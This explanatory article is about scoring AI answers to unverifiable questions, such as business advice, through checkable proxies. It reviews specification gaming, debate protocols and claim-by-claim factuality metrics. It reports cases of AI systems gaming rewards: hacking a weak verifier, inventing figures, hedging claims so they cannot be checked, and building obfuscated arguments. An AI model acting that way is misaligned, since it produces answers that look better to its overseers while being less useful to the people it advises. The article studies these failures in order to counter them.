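# Scoring unverifiable questions through verifiable proxies, and the risk of specification gaming

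## Why some questions cannot be graded, and why substitutes get gamed

Developers improve AI systems largely by scoring their answers and training them to give more of the high-scoring ones. This works well when somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But many questions, especially requests for advice, have no answer that anyone can confirm is right. For these, developers score something related that they can check, such as whether the facts are correct, whether the answer meets a list of criteria, whether its forecasts come true, or whether it agrees with other answers. Each of these is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality people want. The risk is that training raises the proxy score but doesn't improve that quality, or makes it worse.

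Suppose a café owner asks an AI system, "My café makes a steady profit. Should I open a second shop this spring?" The system writes a page of advice and recommends going ahead. Is that a good answer?

Nobody can grade the decision to open a new shop at the time it is made, and hiring better graders would not help much. The shop may need two years before its books show whether it makes money, and training needs scores long before that. Even then, a single outcome doesn't show whether the decision was good, because a sound bet can lose money if the council digs up the street, and a reckless one can make money.

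Another difficulty is that her question is about the difference between a year in which she opens the shop and a year in which she stays put. Only one of those years will happen, so nobody can observe the difference.

Part of the question also depends on what she wants, which she may not have decided. The second shop might earn her more money but take up most of her evenings, and whether that is a good trade has no *ground truth*, meaning a fact that holds independently of the model and the grader. Other parts of the same answer do have one, such as the rent on the empty unit, so it helps to split the answer up before scoring any of it.

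### How a reward trains a model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Researchers call the model in this role a *policy*. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns a numerical *reward*, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with higher rewards more likely. A common version samples a group of answers to one prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts can change the model a lot.

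The procedure receives only the number, which doesn't show whether an answer was right for the wrong reason. The result therefore depends heavily on the *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether an answer passes.

In mathematics and code, verifiers can be strict and easy to run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a well-known recipe. For maths problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers in the required format. The developers left learned reward models (neural networks that estimate how good an answer is) out of this stage because they had seen such models get gamed in large training runs. But rules of this kind do not cover general helpfulness, including questions like the café one. For general helpfulness,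 DeepSeek added learned preference scores in a later stage, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that even in coding, reliably checking a complex solution has become harder than producing one with today's agents. The team studied four kinds of reward and concluded that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model being trained improves.

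*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this weakness with a toy task (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The prompt gives a rule that turns each 1 and each 2 into a pair of digits, then six digits to convert, so a correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the format and the last pair. A model that works out all six pairs earns the full reward, but so does one that works out only the last pair and fills the other ten places with any mixture of 1s and 2s. Because training uses only the differences in reward within a group of answers, a group made up entirely of correct answers and such hacks does not push the model towards the correct ones.

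### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". A student who copies a classmate's homework does this. Many papers call the same behaviour reward hacking.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the classic case. OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. They assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20 percent more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, so the score did not measure how well it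 raced.

In open-ended text, specification gaming can look odder and less like cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training made the chatbot mention them more often, and the habit spread when the company used some of those outputs to train further models. Goblins are easy to spot, but a flawed score for business advice would more likely favour something like a confident tone or length, which a café owner would have no particular reason to notice.

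### Why a good proxy goes bad

Even a carefully chosen proxy can fail this way. It may track quality well on the answers people had when they chose it, but not on other answers.

Suppose developers notice that good business advice tends to contain specific figures, because writers who have researched a question have figures to give. They reward figures, and at first the answers improve. But inventing a figure is easier than finding one, so once honest improvements become harder, the easiest way to earn more reward is to make up figures, such as a precise footfall estimate. The correlation was real among the answers the developers first looked at, but training has since changed the kind of answers the model gives.

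Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization moves a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. They add that any reward reduces many qualities to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. They say this holds for human ratings, ratings by another AI and automatic checks.

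In principle, better optimization makes specification gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a slight error in the specification may do no harm with a weak learning algorithm that never finds the loophole, but a lot of harm with a strong one. Rogero finds that newer models game their scores in more sophisticated ways, though results so far are mixed on whether they do it more often.

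Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the early measurements, using a large reward model in place of a human judge. As they optimized against a proxy, the judge's score first rose and then fell. Training the proxy on more human comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by about 40 percent.

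### How rarely a proxy is safe

Could a careful designer find a proxy that never parts from the real goal? In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a precise question. Write T(π) for the average true reward that a policy π earns and P(π) for its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

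T(π) < T(π′) and P(π) > P(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, and *unhackable* if no such change exists.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second result. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan that either includes or omits each room.

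Suppose the robot now acts partly by chance, as a language model does. If it cleans only the attic every day, it averages 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. If it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten, it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. The second plan is better for the owner, but the proxy that looked safe gives it a lower score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often the policy does each thing. Unless two such functions increase in the same direction or one is constant, some change in behavior raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that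 already score well on the proxy does not avoid the problem. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the choice is among a finite list of policies, given a small extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later supplied. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously, so this exception helps little.

This is somewhat less worrying than it sounds. The theorem establishes that a bad step exists, but training may never take it. In the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts cases that hardly matter in practice, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change but would get no proxy reward for it. Still, a score for factual accuracy will be hackable with respect to good advice however well anyone builds it, so the useful question is when, and how badly, the score diverges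 from the quality of the advice.

### A definition that fits real proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people come to choose a proxy in the first place. They compare everything with a *reference policy*, which stands for ordinary behaviour. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw described it as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the proxy down. Call it π₀, write p and t for the proxy and true reward of a single action in a given situation, and let π be a policy that somebody has optimized for the proxy. Reward hacking has occurred when

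corr(p, t) > 0 under π₀, and yet T(π) < T(π₀).

So the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward across ordinary behaviour, but optimizing it yields less true reward than ordinary behaviour would. Requiring a positive correlation excludes cases like training a model on the exact opposite of the true reward. That would also give bad results, but nobody would call the opposite reward a proxy. A trained policy must also do worse than π₀ to count as hacking, so a merely mediocre one does not qualify.

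Their traffic simulator shows how the correlation breaks. The true goal is a low total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimized average speed, the simulator's autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the designer would not have seen the problem by observing normal driving. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations the reference policy never visits, and that a strong optimizer may exploit those situations.

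Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five settings they tried. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, reference policy | True reward after optimizing the proxy alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic control | Counts average speed, not commute time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
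| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot training | A smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Pays for standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The chatbot row deserves some suspicion because its "true" reward is only a larger reward model. The researchers found that this model could also be hacked with enough optimization pressure, so they did not train on it directly. Keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy, one of several ways to limit gaming, reduced the damage in their tests.

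The café question has a more basic problem, because measuring the correlation requires knowing the true reward for at least a sample of ordinary answers. A traffic simulator can calculate commute times, but nobody can measure how good the advice to the café owner was. Anyone who picks a proxy for it must either assume the correlation or check it against expert opinion, which is another proxy.

### Three questions for any proxy

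That leaves cruder tests, which anyone can apply to a scoring method without knowing the true reward.

1. Does the score contain information from outside the model? A public record of rents does, and so does an event that later happens or fails to happen. A second AI's opinion may add little, because, as Wang and colleagues observe of AI feedback, the reward inherits the supervising model's blind spots.
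2. Can the model raise it without improving the answer? Outside information is no protection by itself. The CoastRunners score came from the game, which counted real hits on real targets, and the boat ran it up without racing.
3. What is left unscored? In the digit task it was ten digits out of twelve. In the café answer it is likely to include what the owner wants.

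## Splitting a question into parts that can and cannot be checked

The page of advice to the café owner makes many statements, and a grader can check some of them right away. Sorting the statements by whether they can be checked shows how much of the answer a proxy could cover.

### Four labels

The sorting takes three steps.

1. List everything the answer asserts, one statement to a line. Split any sentence that asserts two things. (Software can do this for long answers.)
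2. Give each statement one of four labels.
   - A *present fact* is already true or false when the model answers, so somebody can look it up.
   - A *forecast* is about something that events will settle by a given date.
   - An *inference* asserts that something follows from other statements. A checker can test whether it does follow, but the statements underneath may still be false.
   - A *value judgement* depends on what somebody wants.
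3. Write down the check that fits each statement, or "none".

Here is an invented answer to the café owner, sorted this way.

| | Statement | Label | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The empty unit on Mill Street rents for £2,400 a month. | Present fact | The letting agent's listing |
| 2 | Your café made a profit of £38,000 last year. | Present fact | Her accounts |
| 3 | No other café trades within 300 metres of the unit. | Present fact | A map, or a walk |
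| 4 | The lease lets the tenant leave after twelve months. | Present fact | The draft lease |
| 5 | The council has approved 140 flats on the next street. | Present fact | The planning register |
| 6 | The unit already has a working kitchen. | Present fact | A visit |
| 7 | People will be living in the flats by the end of next year. | Forecast | Wait and see |
| 8 | If you open, the new shop will sell at least £11,000 a month by its sixth month. | Forecast | Its till records, if she opens |
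| 9 | Your present profit would cover a year's rent on the unit. | Inference | Arithmetic: 12 × £2,400 = £28,800 |
| 10 | The new shop would be the nearest café to the flats. | Inference | Whether it follows from the map and the planning approval |
| 11 | Growing the business is worth a year of busy evenings. | Value judgement | None; only she can say |
| 12 | So you should open the shop this spring. | Inference | Whether it follows from everything above |

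A grader can check the six facts against the world today, and the rent sum in seconds. The claim about the nearest café doesn't quite follow, because a rival 350 metres from the unit, on the far side of the flats, could be closer to the flats. The grader can check the sales forecast later, but only if she takes the advice. The recommendation depends partly on how she values her evenings, so no grader can approve it without asking her.

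Some statements are hard to label. "The rent is fair" could be a factual claim about local rents or an opinion. A useful test is to ask what observation would show the statement to be false. If nobody can name one, the statement can't be checked, however factual it sounds.

### When true statements add up to bad advice

The advice could be bad even if all six facts were true and the arithmetic were right. The answer never mentions wages or the cost of fitting out the unit, so an owner who reads that her profit would cover the rent may conclude that she can afford to fail. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, defines misleadingness in a way that fits this case, as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true.

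Omissions from the answer matter a lot here. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines groups of AI models discussing facts from news articles, notes that even if many facts survive the discussion, they can mislead once caveats or counterevidence have been dropped. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) finds that methods which check one claim at a time are poorly equipped to catch "montage-style lies", which combine true statements misleadingly. Its remedy begins by separating facts whose order in time matters from facts that hold regardless. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) adds subtler distortions, such as a claim that loses its source. For example, "The letting agent says the street is busy" becomes "the street is busy", and the owner no longer knows that the claim came from someone who wants to let the unit.

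A grader who checks only the facts will miss the many errors that can occur in the steps connecting those facts.

### Answering hard questions through easier ones

Some researchers hoped that splitting could give trustworthy answers to questions too large for any person to judge. They would split the question into smaller ones, and keep splitting those until a person could check each piece.

Beth Barnes described one version on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then give that model sub-tasks and train another model to imitate the whole team. Each repetition adds a layer, until one model imitates a huge tree of people working on sub-tasks.

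AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, follows only one path through the tree of sub-claims. One model defends an answer by splitting it into sub-claims. Its opponent picks the sub-claim that looks false, the defender splits that one in turn, and a human judge rules only on the last and smallest claim. In the café case, the opponent might attack the recommendation, then the claim that her profit would cover the rent, then the rent figure, which the judge checks against the listing. The judge's work stays small even if the original argument is large, provided the opponent can find the weak step.

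### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

A clear example is a debate about a number made by multiplying two large secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into ten sub-claims: no factor in the first tenth of the range, none in the second tenth, and so on. At least one of the ten is false, but identifying it means finding a factor, which RSA encryption relies on being infeasible, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

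Barnes and Christiano describe a method for the dishonest debater that also works on ordinary subjects. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then does the same for the sub-claim. After enough rounds, either the debater is defending something true or the opponent has left many substantial false claims unchallenged. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs.

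A rule against long, delicate arguments would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be long and delicate too. Two of the honest argument trees had around 30 statements when less than half of each tree was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident in a statement at the bottom to side with the honest debater. If 30 statements each have an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 74 percent. Spot checks hardly help, because a checked step is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

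They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would turn up a flaw. The argument must therefore have either few steps or so much redundant support that it would take many errors to overturn the conclusion. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. The café answer has twelve statements, so a careful reader can check every step, which would be much harder for a forty-page business plan with a spreadsheet behind it.

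### What prover-estimator debate proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, defends an answer, and the other is the *estimator*.

1. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
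3. The prover picks a sub-claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that sub-claim, and the steps repeat until a human judges the last one.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the answer implied by its new probabilities for the claim's parts. The prover receives a reward if the two differ in the direction it named, and a penalty if they differ in the other. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

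Suppose the prover tries the same trick with the ten ranges, and exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it obfuscates again, the next error is about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument that confuses both sides.

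The guarantee depends on a property called *stability*. Suppose each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated,

P(the whole answer is wrong) ≤ ρ · ε.

A small ρ means that the whole is not too sensitive to any one part. For example, the claim might be that most published studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because the results of a sixth of all studies would have to change before the majority flipped. If 50 out of 99 do, a single bad study flips the majority, and ρ is 50.

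Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate of *d* rounds, an honest prover that has a stable split and can answer the sub-claims itself gets an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator limits the average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore has to answer nearly all questions correctly to get the full payoff. The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, so the protocol errs towards rejecting arguments, including some correct ones.

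The assumptions are demanding. A stable split has to exist, and the prover has to know the answers to its own sub-claims. Training has to reach an equilibrium in which the estimator responds well to the prover. The human's verdict on the smallest question counts as correct by definition. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* sub-claims per round, which is about 69 billion for twelve sub-claims, so the method suits splits into a few parts at a time. The main theorem originally defined stability incorrectly, and the authors corrected the error in July 2026.

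Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed some of these limits with a simpler protocol. The opponent either shows that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. Suppose the prover asserts that two thirds of the studies support the drug when fewer than half do. Then it has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, and a random pick from those it claims are supportive has at least a one in four chance of hitting a misdescribed one. Under this protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the earlier one covered only the average. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

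Both papers are theoretical, and neither trains a model this way. Their results also fit business advice less well than scientific evidence. The café recommendation probably fails if the sales forecast fails, so it resembles the 50 studies out of 99, and either protocol might reject it even if it is right. No judge can look up next year's sales, and splitting the value judgement into smaller value judgements would not give it a ground truth.

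### Changing the task instead

Developers can also leave the answer whole and change the training task to one with a result they can check.

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned open questions into multiple choice. It used about 20,000 prompts from preference datasets, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The model was shown both answers in random order and had to pick the better one, and a simple rule checked its choice. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters trained this way averaged 40.76 across seven benchmarks, against 37.47 after ordinary training with a reward model. Training on the same pairs with a standard preference method gave only 33.77, so the extra labels alone don't explain the gain. A model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.50 points.

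Training on multiple choice alone made the model's answers much shorter, so the researchers had to mix in a little reward-model training to prevent this. More importantly, the "correct" letter only records which answer the dataset's labeller preferred, so for the café question, the method would reward agreement with that labeller.

*Golden Goose* (2026) takes its answer key from ordinary text. A language model hides a passage of reasoning and writes plausible wrong alternatives, and the model in training has to pick out the original. The reference answer is therefore whatever the text's author wrote, even if it is wrong. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) finds that results also depend on how strong the wrong options are and on whether training and testing use the same number of options.

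Another method keeps the question open but requires a good reference answer written in advance. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the software replaces that answer with the reference, and the reward is the probability the model then assigns to the reference. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) used the probability of the whole reference. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), because multiplying them lets one unexpected synonym make the score very low. They also subtracted the score the reference gets without any reasoning, so that the reward reflects what the reasoning added. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for training with rule-based checks.

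Advice is longer and looser than the answers on those benchmarks, and the results are weaker for long answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested the logarithm of the reference's probability as a reward. On short maths answers, this did about as well as marking answers right or wrong. On long proofs, it only matched supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the reference directly. One model's reasoning also shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, so it had in effect stopped reasoning without lowering its score. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tries to strengthen the signal by giving more weight to the parts of the reference whose probability varies most with the reasoning.

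All these likelihood methods need a reference answer for every prompt, so somebody would have to write one for the café question. If a consultant's reference says to wait a year, a well-argued case for opening now will tend to score badly. The consultant may be right, but the reward would measure how closely an answer matches one expert's opinion.

### How a model can game the labels

If training scores only the statements that a grader can check, it gives the model an incentive to reword doubtful statements until they can't be checked. For example, the model might replace "The new shop will sell at least £11,000 a month by its sixth month", which may turn out to be false, with "The new shop has real potential", which can't be proven false. The reworded answer scores better because it has one fewer likely error, but it no longer includes the number the shop's owner most needed.

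So far this is mostly an argument. Barnes and Christiano did see something similar, but in human debaters facing a human judge, not in models in training. Dishonest debaters dodged precise questions and made ambiguous statements whose meaning they could choose later. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows where the incentive could come from. One of its machine-written guides for an AI judge favours cautious phrases such as "many believe" on subjective or legendary topics, although under the same guide hedging does not excuse errors in details that a judge can verify. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) gives a related theoretical argument that if surprising reports attract more checks, a model can do better by shading its assessments towards what people already expected.

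The closest measurement comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran five methods for training models to be more factual. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, even if it was irrelevant, and 36 percent of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. Another method produced one-word answers to prompts that called for long ones. Both are ways of gaming a score for checkable content, but neither is a retreat into vague language, which the paper did not measure.

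*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a small experiment to test the objection that scoring claims against outcomes teaches a system to make safe, vague ones. The claims instead became sharper over twelve rounds of 1,920 claims each. But they were probabilities about how many test cases a computer program would pass, so each had a definite outcome. A model writing business advice can choose to make claims that have no outcome to check.

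A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would take little work. Developers could apply the four labels to a sample of answers from before and after training and compare how many statements have no check.

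## Checking an answer claim by claim

The six present facts are the easiest part of the café answer to check, and software can do it. The software pulls the factual claims out of an answer, looks for evidence on each one, and reports the share that the evidence supports, known as *factual precision*. Researchers developed this method to measure how often language models make things up. It is important to know how accurate the measurement is before training a model to raise the score.

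### The five steps

1. *Extract the claims.* A language model rewrites the answer as *atomic claims*, short statements with one piece of information each. "The unit has a working kitchen and rents for £2,400 a month" becomes two claims.
2. *Make each claim clear on its own.* "It lets the tenant leave after twelve months" becomes "The lease on the Mill Street unit lets the tenant leave after twelve months", because a search for "it" finds nothing useful.
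3. *Retrieve evidence.* The software searches an encyclopedia, the web or a set of documents.
4. *Judge support.* A verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim next to the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. *Aggregate.* The software turns the verdicts into one number.

Suppose the checker has every source it needs to check the café answer: the letting agent's listing, the owner's accounts, a map, the draft lease, the planning register and notes from a visit. It finds support for five of the six facts. The sixth, the claim about twelve months, fails because the draft lease lets the tenant leave only after twenty-four months. Factual precision is 5/6, or 83 percent.

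Extracting claims from an answer requires care. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results, sets four rules for a well-formed claim. It must be faithful to the answer, state a single proposition, make sense on its own, and be about the world, not the source.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Today's tools largely build on three systems. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims in a response that are supported, averaged over the prompts the model answered. They scored claims rather than whole sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

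The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but business advice fits the last one badly. The error about the lease could cost the café owner another twelve months' rent, or £28,800, but it lowers the score as much as an error about the kitchen would.

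SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could handle other subjects. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE kept FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged. It added a step that fills in vague references and another that drops irrelevant claims.

Song and colleagues objected that both systems extract every statement, including opinions and figures of speech, and lower a model's score when they find no evidence for one. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims that an outside source could confirm, and skips advice, opinions and hypotheticals. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so it can write claims that make sense on their own without a separate step to repair them. A checker that extracted all twelve statements in the café answer and found evidence for only five would give it 42 percent. VeriScore's rules would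 leave out the recommendation and the value judgement.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search | Google Search, up to ten results per claim |
| Claims that count | All | All that pass a relevance check | Only those an outside source could confirm |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### The constant K

Precision alone rewards saying very little, since one safe fact scores 100 percent. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add an estimate of recall, meaning how much of what belongs in the answer is there. Write C for the number of claims extracted, S for the number supported and K for the number of supported claims that counts as enough. Then

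P = S / C, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with a score of 0 if S is 0. As long as S is no larger than K, this simplifies to 2S / (C + K).

Nobody knows how many facts a complete answer should contain, so K is set by convention. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test. That median ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations to 32 for a set of fact-seeking prompts. The café answer, with S = 5 and C = 6, scores 0.59 when K is 11 and 0.26 when K is 32.

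The effect is just as large in published results. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. *FactAlign* (2024) set K to 100. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of *supported* claims. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the metric has the same name. K also favours long answers. In tests by Song and colleagues, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0, which they attribute to the first version's shorter responses.

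A small change in the formula can also reward false claims. *VeriFastScore*, a faster successor to VeriScore, defines recall as C / K, so unsupported claims count towards it. With K at 11, the café answer scores 0.66 under that formula, and adding one more false claim raises it to 0.67.

### Faster versions

The original VeriScore is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *VeriFastScore* that it needed about 60 model calls and searches, and around 100 seconds, to score a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, after a search on each sentence. Their version was 6.6 times faster, and its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The two agreed less closely on individual claims. The fast version produced the same claim with the same verdict 66 percent of the time,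 gave a different verdict 18 percent of the time and missed the claim 15 percent of the time.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2026) kept VeriScore's steps but ran them in parallel, which cut the time per response from two minutes to under five seconds. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence with a trained agent that groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only when it is unsure. This saves money, but when the agent approves a claim without searching, it has checked the claim only against its own memory.

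Language models, at least older ones, check claims more accurately with evidence than from memory. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge biographies written by InstructGPT without any evidence, it estimated their precision at 82.1 percent. When they gave it Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6 percent, much closer to the human figure of 42.5 percent.

### How splitting and merging change the score

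The score depends on how the software divides the text. The café answer states the same six facts in every row below, and only the lease claim is false.

| How the checker divides the facts | Supported | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six claims, as listed | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| The claim about 140 flats on the next street becomes three claims | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| The lease and kitchen claims become one | 4 of 5 | 80% |
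| Two sentences with three facts each | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| The whole answer as one unit | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Claim extractors sometimes make claims too broad and sometimes too narrow. When people revised the claims that InstructGPT had extracted for FActScore, they split them in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." In 360 comparisons of claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, three raters preferred SAFE's list only 26 times.

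VeriScore can extract claims that the original text didn't make. From a sentence that listed unpredictable weather among the challenges of a rainforest, it extracted the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. Some sentences are also hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a victory in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether the victory solidified the reputation.

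Amatya and colleagues found that when the same extractor was used to score the same responses twice, the two claim lists were identical for fewer than half of them. Small differences between two models' scores may therefore come from the extraction.

### Agreement with human checkers

People agree well on simple facts. Min and colleagues had two people label the claims in a tenth of their biographies of 183 subjects, and the labels matched for 88 to 96 percent of claims, depending on which system wrote the text. Song and colleagues gave three annotators 50 claims with search results, and all three agreed on 82 percent of them. Their kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the study of Google's AI summaries, two annotators reached 0.85 on whether claims from 100 summaries were well formed, and 0.94 on whether the cited pages supported them.

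Agreement is much lower on claims that require judgement. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts check claims in AI-written news reporting, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a similar scale. Most of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, the experts might accept the same evidence of what countries have said about the UN Security Council but disagree on whether it justifies the words "most states". Business advice has many claims that require this kind of judgement, such as "the street is busy".

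How closely the software agrees with people depends on whether one compares averages or single claims. Min and colleagues report that their automatic estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human score for each of three systems, but they needed different estimators to do so. One was within 1.5 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. A verifier built on ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than that estimator but overestimated ChatGPT's own precision by 6.8 points, because it erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. The less accurate estimator came closer on average because its errors in the two directions cancelled out.

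Errors that cancel out over hundreds of biographies are acceptable when ranking models, but they are still a problem for someone who wants to know whether a claim about her lease is true, or for a training method that rewards one answer over another.

### What goes wrong

Missing evidence causes most of the errors. Min and colleagues sorted 30 mistakes that their ChatGPT verifier made, and in 21 the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. In five, other passages distracted the verifier. In only one did it misjudge the right passage.

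A claim labelled "unsupported" has rarely been shown to be false. Human annotators in Song and colleagues' study checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported. The evidence contradicted only nine of the other 144. The rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. The researchers searched at length for evidence on one such claim, that Japanese people saw stuffed tigers before the Meiji era (which began in 1868), and found nothing for or against it.

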